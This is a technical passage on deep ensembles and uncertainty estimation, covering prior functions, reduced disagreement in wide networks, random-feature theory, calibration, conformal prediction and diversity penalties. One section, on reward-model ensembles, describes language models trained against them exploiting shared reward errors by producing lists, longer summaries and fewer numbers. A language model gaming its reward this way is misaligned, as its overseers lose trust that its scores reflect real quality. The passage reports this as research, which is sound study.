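The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so Hein and colleagues caution that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Measurements such as prices, distances or concentrations have no such natural limit.

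### Adding a fixed random function

Osband and colleagues proposed prior functions to create disagreement where there are no data. Each member is the sum of a trainable network and a second, random network that never changes. The procedure for one member is:

1. Draw random starting weights for the trainable network.
2. Perturb the training data, either by adding noise to the outcomes or by resampling.
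3. Draw the weights of the second network at random and freeze them. This network is the prior function.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of the two fits the perturbed data.

At the training inputs, the trainable network has to cancel the prior function and add the outcome. Elsewhere, it usually fails to cancel the prior function. In the eleven-point example, suppose one member's prior function is 2 at $x=-1$ and 3 at $x=-2$. The trainable network learns −2 at $x=-1$ and might extrapolate to −2.2 at $x=-2$. The member's prediction is the sum of the two, which is 0 at the training point and 0.8 at $x=-2$. Another member with a different prior function might predict −1.2 there. The members now disagree on the left as well, although every outcome on that side was zero.

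The method works only if the trainable network does not exactly cancel the prior function everywhere. If it did, the disagreement between members would vanish again.

For linear models with Gaussian noise, the procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior. A model with one unknown number shows why. Let the prior for a delay, in minutes, have mean 0 and variance $\lambda = 4$, and let there be one measurement $y$ with noise variance $\sigma^2=1$. Each member draws a value $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and a perturbed measurement $\tilde y$ with mean $y$ and variance 1. It then chooses the correction $\theta$ that minimises

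$$(\tilde y-\tilde\theta-\theta)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\theta^2.$$

The resulting estimate is

$$\tilde\theta+\theta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,\tilde\theta + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\sigma^2}\,\tilde y = 0.2\,\tilde\theta + 0.8\,\tilde y.$$

The estimate's variance across members is $0.2^2\times 4 + 0.8^2\times 1 = 0.8$, which is also the posterior variance, $\lambda\sigma^2/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. If the measurements were not perturbed, the variance would be only 0.16, and without the draws from the prior, it would be 0.64. With neither, all members would give the same estimate. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves the corresponding results for linear regression with any number of inputs and with noise that varies between them.

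The result doesn't carry over exactly to neural networks. He and colleagues point out that even in the infinitely wide limit, the original procedure ignores the difference between $K$ and $\Theta$. Their own added function corrects for this difference. Abbas and colleagues showed with small networks that prior functions also do not remove errors that members share on familiar inputs.

### Results with prior functions

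Osband and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which an agent rarely receives a reward. In one, the agent crosses an $N \times N$ grid in $N$ steps. It receives a small penalty for each step to the right and reaches the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward. They compared ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows. Only the ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. At $N = 60$, $N^3$ is 216,000 and $2^N$ is about $10^{18}$.

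A second task was to swing up a pole hanging from a moving cart and balance it, with a reward only while the pole was upright and centred. The ensemble with prior functions learned to do this, but no other method ever achieved a positive total reward. Prior functions also made a large difference on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

These successes show that members disagreed enough for the agent to explore. The spread could still have been the wrong size, because exploration only requires some member to predict a high value for an untried state.

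He et al. trained ensembles on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset in date order and tested them on later flights. Bayesian deep ensembles had slightly higher prediction error than plain ones when the test flights followed directly after the training flights, but lower error as the gap grew. On a mixture of MNIST digits and unfamiliar letters, Bayesian ensembles of ten made over 15% fewer errors than the alternatives among predictions with at least 60% confidence, though their error on digits increased by around 0.2%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, there was no clear difference.

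Dwaracherla and colleagues scored joint predictions, which assign a probability to several outcomes together. This test is more sensitive to disagreement because two ensembles can agree on each outcome separately and still differ on joint ones, just as Anna and Ben agreed about one day's rain but not about two days together.

On artificial classification problems with 100 inputs, ensembles of 100 networks, with or without prior functions, predicted single outcomes no better than one network did. Prior functions significantly improved joint predictions of ten outcomes. On CIFAR-10, with training sets of 10 to 50,000 images, they again improved joint predictions but not single ones, and they helped most when there were few training images. The advantage almost disappeared when 25% of the images in five of the ten classes had wrong labels. All these tests used inputs from the same distribution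 as the training data, so they provide little evidence about inputs far from it.

### Who chooses the prior?

A prior function needs a scale $\beta$, which multiplies its output. Doubling $\beta$ quadruples the variance that the prior functions contribute where training has no influence. In the pole-balancing task, an agent with a small $\beta$ settled too early on staying still to avoid the penalty for moving. A large $\beta$ slowed learning because the trainable networks had to cancel larger prior outputs.

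Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to the scale as long as it was roughly right, but they had to search for the right range. For CIFAR-10, they tried scales from 1 to 30, a 900-fold range in variance. They used 30 for their ensembles of 100 networks but 3 in a variant with 1% of the labels randomised.

Bayesian deep ensembles have no separate $\beta$ for the added function, but they face the same problem in classification. He et al. trained their classifiers on squared error, with classes coded as numbers, and had to choose the size $\kappa$ of those numbers. A larger $\kappa$ raises the mean prediction but not the spread, so the ensemble becomes more confident. When they tuned $\kappa$ for each method on familiar images, the corrected ensembles had no clear advantage on the mixture of CIFAR-10 and house numbers. With one untuned value for all methods,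 the corrected ensembles did better on the mixture and slightly worse on CIFAR-10 alone.

One objection is that, far from the data, the uncertainty estimate is then just the prior that someone chose. This is literally true in the linear case, where the spread along a direction equals the prior variance if the data contain no information about that direction. A Bayesian would reply that this is correct, since the exact posterior has the same property.

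A plain ensemble also involves a choice of prior, because its starting functions act as one. The variance of that prior depends on the initialisation scheme, which engineers select to make training work well. Osband and colleagues suggest that one advantage of a separate prior function is that the starting weights no longer have to both act as a prior and help training.

The form of the prior matters as well as its scale. For the ReLU network without bias terms, the variance of a random function is proportional to the squared length of the input. If such networks were used as prior functions for images, halving every pixel's brightness would cut the prior variance to a quarter, whether or not the image showed something familiar.

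An error of 15 minutes on the snowy morning would have been unlikely under prior functions with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, but unremarkable under prior functions with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. Both ensembles could fit the dry mornings equally well, but records of snowy journeys in a neighbouring town would help to choose between them.

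## Why disagreement shrinks in larger and pretrained networks

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that ensemble members disagreed less as the networks grew. They had expected more disagreement, because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, and varied the width of the layers and the number of training images. On MNIST digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy held up.

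Fellaji and Pennerath found that mutual information on CIFAR-10 photographs was low for wide networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest. They call this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". There, mutual information was lower on unfamiliar house numbers than on familiar photographs, so the AUROC for detecting the house numbers fell below 0.5. The same happened with narrow networks trained on many images, and the researchers could not explain why.

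### Less disagreement, slightly better detection

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) repeated the MNIST experiment and published the averages. His narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and his widest had 128 times as many. The AUROC in the table measures how well mutual information distinguishes Fashion-MNIST clothing images from digits.

| Width | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC |
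|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Wider networks made fewer errors on digits, so some of the fall in mutual information there may be justified. But the error rate fell by only a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%, while mutual information fell by three quarters. On clothing, mutual information halved, although none of the networks had learned anything about clothes.

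Detection still improved slightly because mutual information fell faster on digits than on clothing. The average for clothing was 5.7 times the average for digits in the narrowest networks and 11.5 times in the widest. Both averages shrank, which the AUROC does not show but which would affect a detector with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, the average clothing picture would trigger an alarm in the narrow networks but not in the wide ones.

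### Why averages of networks agree

Kirsch's explanation begins with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose there are $S$ sub-ensembles of $M$ networks each, all trained on the same data with different random seeds. The argument has three steps:

1. The average prediction of each sub-ensemble estimates the same quantity, which is the average prediction over all possible seeds.
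2. As $M$ grows, every sub-ensemble's average approaches this quantity, by the law of large numbers.
3. The sub-ensembles therefore make almost the same predictions, and the mutual information computed from their averages approaches zero.

The individual networks disagree as much as before. The chain rule for mutual information shows where their disagreement goes:

$$\text{total among all networks} = \text{between sub-ensembles} + \text{average within sub-ensembles}.$$

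Larger sub-ensembles move disagreement from the first term on the right to the second, where a comparison of averages can't detect it.

Suppose half of a large collection of networks give a mushroom a 0.9 probability of being edible, and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information among single networks is 0.53 bits. Averaging the networks in random pairs before comparing them lowers it to 0.27 bits, and averaging in random groups of twelve lowers it to 0.04 bits. The predictive entropy is 1 bit in all three cases.

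Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. He compared them first individually, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those images slowly declined. He considers the decline large enough to erase the ensemble's advantage over simpler detection methods.

Part of the drop in mutual information comes from having fewer groups, not larger ones. If single networks' predictions have variance $v$, the expected variance between the averages of $S$ groups is

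$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)\frac{v}{24/S} = \frac{S-1}{24}\,v.$$

Disagreement is 23 times smaller between two groups than among 24 single networks. Averaging within groups accounts for a factor of 12. The remaining factor of about 1.9 comes from having only two groups.

Kirsch also found the effect in random forests, each of which averages many decision trees. Anyone with access to all the networks can compare them directly instead of comparing averages of them. The effect would matter more if a single large network did the averaging internally.

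### Does a wide network average within itself?

Each output of a wide layer is a sum over many units. Kirsch proposes that a wide network may therefore act as an implicit ensemble, whose parts disagree but whose output is close to their average. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its mutual information would shrink with width.

To look for such parts, he took one MNIST network with 64 times the base width and trained ten masks, each switching off some of its weights. The training favoured masks that differed from one another and still classified the training digits well. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

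This result is consistent with the hypothesis, but Kirsch says it is not proof. The training rewarded the masks for being different, so it may have created some of the disagreement instead of uncovering it. The ten separately trained networks are also a weak baseline, because at that width their mutual information on digits had already fallen to about a quarter of the narrowest networks' value. When Kirsch used predictive entropy to detect clothing, the ten sub-networks did worse than the original network.

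Kirsch also tested large pretrained image classifiers, which average information from different parts of a picture before choosing a class. He removed the averaging step to get a separate prediction for each part and treated these predictions as ensemble members. For the residual networks he tested, disagreement among the largest sets of parts identified images with low accuracy and high NLL better than the original network's entropy did. Calibration was worse, however, and Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising". The predictions can also disagree because the object fills only some parts of the picture, which is different from disagreement about what the object is.

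### What the variance measures in random-feature models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a related result for a simpler kind of model, the random-feature model. The hidden layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the output weights. Each hidden unit's output is a random feature of the input. A model with $D$ features and $N$ training examples is overparameterised if $D > N$.

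The main theorem states that the average prediction of infinitely many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one, at every input. It relies on the following assumptions:

- All members train on the same examples, and each has its own independently drawn features.
- Each member starts with output weights of zero and fits the training data exactly, without regularisation. With a small penalty on large weights, the two predictions can differ, but by at most a constant times the penalty's strength.
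- Extreme feature values are rare, and every member has enough distinct features to fit any set of training outcomes. ReLU features do not strictly meet the second condition, but smooth functions arbitrarily close to them do.

The meaning of the ensemble's variance follows directly. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean is the infinitely wide model. If $h_D(x)$ is the prediction of a model with $D$ features and $h_\infty(x)$ that of the infinitely wide one, then

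$$\mathrm{Var}(h_D(x)) = \mathbb{E}\left[(h_D(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\right].$$

The variance therefore measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member became infinitely wide, not how far the prediction is from the truth. If an infinitely wide model predicted 30 minutes for the snowy morning, members of finite width would scatter around 30. Their spread would measure only their distance from 30 and would leave out the 15-minute error, which would be part of the shared error.

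Earlier analyses often assumed that the features behave like independent Gaussian variables. Under that assumption, the variance has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_D(x)) = V(x)\,\frac{Y^\top K(X,X)^{-1}\,Y}{D-N-1}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outcomes, $K$ is the average product of a random feature's values at two inputs, and $V(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with prior covariance $K$. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a joint Gaussian distribution on the function's values. The fraction is the same for every $x$, so the ensemble's variance rises and falls with the posterior variance. Dern and colleagues conclude that the Gaussian assumption would justify using the ensemble's variance as a measure of uncertainty.

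Even then, the variance would usually be the wrong size. If the outcomes come from the Gaussian process itself, the numerator of the fraction is $N$ on average. With six training points and 200 features, the ensemble's variance is then about 6/193, or 3%, of the posterior variance. The two are equal only when $D = 2N+1$, which is 13 features for six training points. Adding features shrinks the ensemble's variance without changing what we can learn about the function from the data.

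Real features may not fit the Gaussian assumption. If an input has only a few components, a ReLU unit's outputs at the training inputs can determine its weights, and therefore its output everywhere else. The values at training and test inputs are then not independent, and the ensemble's variance can differ from the posterior variance in shape as well as size. Dern and colleagues found large differences in shape in a test with six training points and 200 ReLU features.

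### Do infinitely wide members coincide?

Kirsch connects his hypothesis to the theory of infinitely wide networks. He writes that such networks with the same architecture converge to the same function whatever their random starting weights. This conflicts with the neural tangent kernel formula given earlier, in which part of each member's random starting function survives training. That part differs between members, so infinitely wide members can still disagree.

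Kirsch's claim is correct if every member outputs zero at every input before training, as in Dern and colleagues' theorem, because no starting function is then left over. The members in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) also coincide at infinite width, but for a different reason. They are random-feature models trained with a penalty on large weights, and this training problem has a single solution wherever the weights start.

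Suppose each random-feature model is trained without a penalty, and its output weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent changes only the part of these weights that affects predictions at the training inputs. The rest keeps its starting value and, with Gaussian features, adds $V(x)(D-N)/D$ to the variance. The table shows the total variance as a percentage of the posterior variance, for six training points and outcomes drawn from the Gaussian process. These figures were calculated from the formulas above and do not appear in either paper.

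| Features per member | Output weights start at zero | Output weights start at random |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 100% | 154% |
| 20 | 46% | 116% |
| 200 | 3% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.3% | 100% |

Extra width removes disagreement caused by different features, but not disagreement caused by different starting functions. In the last two rows, the random start raises the spread from almost nothing to the full posterior variance. Some variance also remains if training changes every layer.

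The theory of infinite width therefore doesn't explain Kirsch's MNIST results by itself. Another possible cause is that wider classifiers are more confident. When members are confident, they can have different log-odds but almost the same probabilities, as with the 60 cm mushroom. The mutual information is 0.019 bits for two members with log-odds of 1.5 and 2.5, but only 0.0004 bits for two with log-odds of 5.5 and 6.5.

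Confidence does appear to have risen in Kirsch's experiments. The difference in average predictive entropy between clothing and digits fell by 0.207, from 0.482 in the narrowest networks to 0.275 in the widest, while mutual information on clothing fell by only 0.118. Unless entropy on digits increased, the individual members must also have become more certain about the clothing pictures.

### Comparing ensembles with larger single networks

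In real networks, too, ensemble variance seems related to the benefit of a larger model. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single network four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier score on familiar CIFAR-10 images (0.084) and on newly collected images of the same classes (0.210).

For each image, Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one small network's Brier score. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones. Since the average gain from ensembling equals the variance of the members' probabilities, they conclude that this variance indicates how much a larger model would help.

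The correlation between the ensemble's improvements and the wide network's does not by itself show what the variance measures. Both improvements are measured against the same small network, so both tend to be large wherever that network did badly. In control comparisons, improvements were about as closely correlated between two ensembles, or two single networks, with similar performance. The ensemble and the wide network are therefore hard to tell apart on this test.

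In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues tested whether ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on corrupted images and on new photographs of the same classes. As in earlier work, the variance was higher on the shifted images. But among images on which the individual members were equally unsure on average, the variance was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images.

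An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the variance across members is 0.01 on clear images and 0.05 on difficult ones, where each member is uncertain. If 10% of familiar images and 40% of shifted ones are difficult, the average variance rises from 0.014 to 0.026. Yet the members disagree no more about a difficult shifted image than about a difficult familiar one, so the rise in variance adds no information about unfamiliarity beyond the members' own uncertainty.

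Abe and colleagues had expected more disagreement on shifted images at every level of member uncertainty. The posterior variance did behave this way in an example where they could do exact Bayesian inference. They therefore advise caution in treating ensemble variance as epistemic uncertainty and the members' own uncertainty as aleatoric. But their shifted images all belonged to classes from the training data, so the result may not hold for new classes.

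Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve predictions, and training a single network that performs equally well is not always easy.

### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained model

The language models in an ensemble are often fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, which is another reason their predictions agree. Engineers do this because pretraining on a large body of text takes far more computation than fine-tuning for a task. Much of the evidence concerns reward models, which score a text by how much people are likely to prefer it. Developers use these scores to train other language models or to choose between their answers.

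Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained model in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned all its weights on a resampled set of human preferences between summaries. The ensemble's predictions were well calibrated, but when they used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons to label next, the ensemble learned no faster than when they chose at random.

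To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the true probability of each label, so they could compare the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was at most 0.36. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but did not compare them with separately pretrained members.

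For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds and different samples of the same body of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On familiar data, the 25 models in each set had almost the same accuracy.

They next used each reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post and had the other reward models score the winner. Before selection, all the reward models gave the same average score. The table shows the average scores of the winning summaries. The last column is the gap between the first two scores as a percentage of the gap between the first and third.

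| Parameters | Model that chose the summary | Others, same pretraining | Others, different pretraining | Share of gap found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 | 27% |
| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 47% |

A reward model tends to choose summaries that it overrates. Models from the same pretraining run overrated many of the same summaries, so scoring with them revealed less than half as much overrating as scoring with separately pretrained models. For answers in a dialogue, it revealed 36% to 59% as much. These figures may overstate the share of all overrating that models from the same run reveal, because separately pretrained models can also share errors.

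Ensembles of five reward models reduced the problem. With the largest models, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles with shared pretraining and 90.0% for ensembles with separate pretraining. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so the figures may be too favourable. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a language model on the average scores of the largest reward models, with the weakest constraint on how far it could move from the original model. Shared and separate pretraining then gave almost the same result (2.36 and 2.37, compared with 1.73 for a single reward model).

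Most of the improvement came from averaging the members' scores. Subtracting the standard deviation of those scores from the average should discourage summaries the members disagree about, but it helped only slightly with the smallest models. With the largest models, it lowered the two ensembles' success rates from 87.3% to 87.2% and from 90.0% to 89.5%.

Some errors survived even when the members had different pretraining. About 8% of the answers in the dialogue data contained lists. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% when the reward came from the ensemble, and also when it came from any one of three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length, except when the model was trained for factual accuracy. Those summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. All members rewarded these changes, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the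 errors.

An ensemble underestimates its uncertainty more on texts from a language model trained against it than on randomly chosen texts. If only one member overrates a kind of answer, the others lower its average score, but if all members overrate it, the average stays high and the language model learns to produce more of it. Training therefore moves the language model towards the errors that the members share.

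Some ensembles share even more of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a common design in which a pretrained model turns each text into an embedding (a list of numbers), and members differ only in the small networks on top of it, called heads. If a good answer and a bad one have the same embedding, every head gives both the same score. Linear heads fully trained on the same data can also end up identical, as logistic regression models do. The design in *RewardUQ* uses heads with hidden layers and penalises each for moving away from its random starting weights, which helps keep them different.

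Heads can also appear to disagree when they do not. Preference data only determine differences between scores, so one head might give two answers scores of 5 and 4, while another gives them 1 and 0. Both heads prefer the first answer by the same margin, but the standard deviation of their scores for that answer is 2.8 (with divisor $M-1$). The penalty also reduces this false disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues instead penalised reward models when the two scores in a pair did not add up to zero.

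Another design uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additions to the weights inside the network and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were better than linear heads at preventing language models from exploiting errors in the reward. LoRA members can differ in how they process a text as well as in how they score its embedding. The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned could also differ in both ways, but those with the same pretraining still overrated many of the same summaries.

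## Correcting, widening or replacing the spread

An engineer can rescale a finished ensemble's variance using held-out data, or change the training to make members disagree more. Some methods replace disagreement with a measure of how far an input lies from the training data.

### One factor for every variance

The simplest correction multiplies every variance by a constant $c$. If held-out example $i$ has error $e_i$ and stated variance $v_i$, the constant that minimises the Gaussian NLL over $n$ examples is

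$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e_i^2}{v_i}.$$

Suppose an ensemble predicts a standard deviation of 2 minutes on familiar mornings, but its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. Then $c$ is 9, and multiplying the variance by $c$ widens the 80% interval from ±2.6 to ±7.7 minutes and raises its coverage from 33% to 80%.

After a shift, the factor works only if the errors and the stated standard deviation have grown in the same proportion. Let $r_0$ be the ratio of the first to the second on familiar data and $r_1$ the ratio after the shift. The rescaled 80% intervals then contain a share

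$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.2816\,\frac{r_0}{r_1}\right)-1$$

of the outcomes, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

| Mornings | Stated standard deviation (minutes) | Standard deviation of errors (minutes) | Ratio | Coverage before scaling | Coverage with factor 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2 | 6 | 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Heavy rain | 5 | 15 | 3 | 33% | 80% |
| Snow | 3 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 56% |
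| School holidays | 6 | 12 | 2 | 48% | 95% |

The errors are equally large in rain and snow, but the members' disagreement is correspondingly large only in rain. The correction factor would have to be 25 for snow and 4 for the holidays, and we can't estimate either number from familiar mornings.

A single factor also leaves the proportions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty unchanged. Fitting separate factors for the average learned variance and the spread can help if the two vary differently across inputs. Suppose the learned variance is 16 everywhere, the spread is 1 on ordinary roads and 4 near roadworks, and the mean squared errors are 20 and 32. Multiplying the learned variance by 1 and the spread by 4 fits both groups, since 16 + 4 × 1 = 20 and 16 + 4 × 4 = 32. But if journeys near roadworks are also noisier, scaling the spread this way misclassifies noise as epistemic uncertainty.

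For classifiers, the usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ fitted on held-out data. With two classes and $T=2$, log-odds of 4 become 2, and the probability falls from 98% to 88%. This corrects average confidence, but scaling each member before averaging also changes the mutual information. Two members with log-odds of 5.5 and 6.5 have a mutual information of 0.0004 bits, and $T=4$ raises it to 0.0017 bits, although the networks themselves have not changed. Like the variance factor, a temperature fitted on familiar data can fail when the data shift, as it did on Ovadia and colleagues' corrupted images.

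### Conformal intervals

The factor of 9 gives 80% coverage only because the errors in the example are Gaussian. Conformal prediction needs no assumption about their shape. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. For each of $n$ held-out examples, divide the absolute error by the stated standard deviation to get a score.
2. Sort the scores. For 80% coverage, take the one in position $0.8(n+1)$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
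3. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus $q$ stated standard deviations.

With nine examples, $q$ is the eighth smallest score. If the scores are 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 3.1, 3.9 and 5.2, then $q=3.9$, and a stated standard deviation of 2 minutes gives an interval of ±7.8 minutes.

The coverage guarantee requires the held-out examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the ten possible ranks, so it has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than $q$, even if the ensemble's spread is uninformative.

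The 80% coverage is an average over inputs, so it could be 85% on the nine tenths of mornings that are dry and 35% on the rest. Exchangeability also fails when a snowy morning follows nine dry ones, because the snowy morning's score comes from a different distribution. On the snowy morning in the first section, the stated standard deviation was 2 minutes, so the conformal interval would be ±7.8 minutes around a prediction that is 15 minutes too low on average.

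### Rewarding disagreement during training

A diversity penalty adds a reward for disagreement to the training loss. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such penalties on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. Their analysis uses a version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity that holds for any convex loss, with diversity in place of the ambiguity:

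$$\text{ensemble's loss} = \text{members' average loss} - \text{diversity}.$$

More diversity therefore helps only if it rises by more than the members' average loss does.

Encouraging diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it worsened accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. On ImageNet, the strongest penalty lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of three from 71.49% to 70.16%. Discouraging diversity was mostly harmless in large networks, where 74% of 149 ensembles did as well as before or better. NLL, calibration and accuracy on newly collected images followed similar trends.

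Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the penalty's effect on predictions that were already correct and confident. If three members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99, the ensemble's NLL is 0.010. If a penalty lowers one member's probability to 0.80, diversity rises from 0 to 0.005, but the ensemble's NLL rises to 0.076. Avoiding such cases would require knowing in advance which predictions are wrong. An ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the test images on which disagreement rose.

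In regression, one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate, and Abe and colleagues found that large regression ensembles can benefit from a diversity penalty. But if the training loss measures only the accuracy of the average, members can move apart in offsetting directions without changing the loss, which can make the spread meaningless. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) describes a similar effect, in which joint training inflates the members' apparent diversity, and reports that jointly trained ensembles generally do worse than independently trained ones.

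Diversity penalties can increase the spread, but the engineer chooses by how much when setting the penalty's weight. The penalties in these tests also act on the training inputs, where outcomes are available. They contain no information about how large the error is in the snow.

### Mixing architectures and settings

Members with different architectures or hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) can reveal errors that identical designs share. In an earlier section, the network's regularisation shrank every estimated roadworks delay by a fifth. If three members instead shrink their estimates by nothing, a tenth and a fifth, they predict 10, 9 and 8 minutes on average for a true delay of 10 minutes. The squared error of the combined prediction is 1, and the spread from the different settings is 0.67. For a true delay of 2 minutes, the figures are 0.04 and 0.027. The spread now grows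 with the bias, which it did not do when all members had the same regularisation. It still does not reflect errors common to every setting.

Abe and colleagues also compared mixed and uniform ensembles of four networks, using 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. When the members were equally good on average, the mixed ensembles were usually slightly better. But choosing stronger networks improved the ensemble much more than choosing more varied ones. The strongest networks made very similar predictions, so the best ensembles had little diversity. Selecting members for predictive performance alone may therefore produce a small spread.

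### A posterior around each member

An ordinary member is a single setting of the weights. A local posterior replaces it with a distribution over nearby settings, which contributes its own variance:

$$\text{variance of the mean prediction} = \text{average local variance} + \text{spread between members}.$$

When all members reach the same solution, as in linear regression, a posterior around that solution still measures the remaining uncertainty about the coefficients. A local posterior can therefore supply part of the data variance that a plain ensemble omits, but it can't correct a bias that shifts the centre of every local distribution.

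*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on images, sentences and molecules. The researchers trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and formed ensembles of up to 20. One method, SWAG, continues training at a constant learning rate and fits a Gaussian to the weights it passes through. Another, the last-layer Laplace approximation, fits a Gaussian to the final layer's weights only. The table shows results on CIFAR-100.

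| Members | NLL, plain | NLL, SWAG | NLL, last-layer Laplace | ECE, plain | ECE, SWAG | ECE, last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.997 | 6.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.884 | 1.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 3.4% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 4.4% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.779 | 4.9% | 7.9% | 8.2% |

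Local posteriors clearly helped a single network, but the plain ensemble had the lower NLL with five or more members. Across datasets, plain ensembles ranked best on average with 10 or 20 members, although some local posteriors stayed slightly ahead on the molecules.

The calibration figures fit the rule that averaging calibrated members tends to make an ensemble underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues tuned the local posterior of each network separately, and they suggest this may be why the combination does badly. When they shrank the local distributions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the NLL improved in all but one case, while drawing more samples did not help.

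On unfamiliar inputs, ensembles with local posteriors had slightly better AUROCs at every size. With 10 or more members, the advantage was very small and came with worse predictions on familiar data. SWAG also stored 100 weight vectors per member for most architectures, so an ensemble of five takes roughly as much memory as 500 networks. Jordahn and colleagues recommend plain ensembles when memory allows many members, and suggest last-layer methods when it does not.

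### The conflictual loss

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose two requirements for any measure of epistemic uncertainty. It should not rise when the training set grows, and it should not fall when the model becomes more flexible. As in the earlier experiments on wide networks, deep ensembles failed the second requirement. Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks failed it too. Label smoothing and a confidence penalty, two common techniques against overconfidence, did not help.

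For exact Bayesian inference, they prove that the first requirement holds on average. If $Y$ is the outcome to be predicted and $Y'$ is a new observation, the expected fall in mutual information is

$$I(Y;Y') \geq 0,$$

the information that one outcome carries about the other before the parameters are known. Ben, who thinks that the chance of rain is either 50% or 90%, starts with a mutual information of 0.147 bits. After one day's weather he should expect 0.121 bits. The fall of 0.025 bits (before rounding) is the information that one day's weather gives him about another's. A particular observation can still raise the uncertainty in some models.

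Fellaji and colleagues conclude that ensembles break the requirements because they approximate the posterior badly. They propose the conflictual loss, which adds a regularisation term meant to maximise epistemic uncertainty when there are no data. With ten classes, mutual information reaches its maximum of 3.32 bits when every member is certain and the members' predictions are spread equally over the classes. To have the intended effect, the term must therefore push members towards conflicting predictions, which the training data then have to override.

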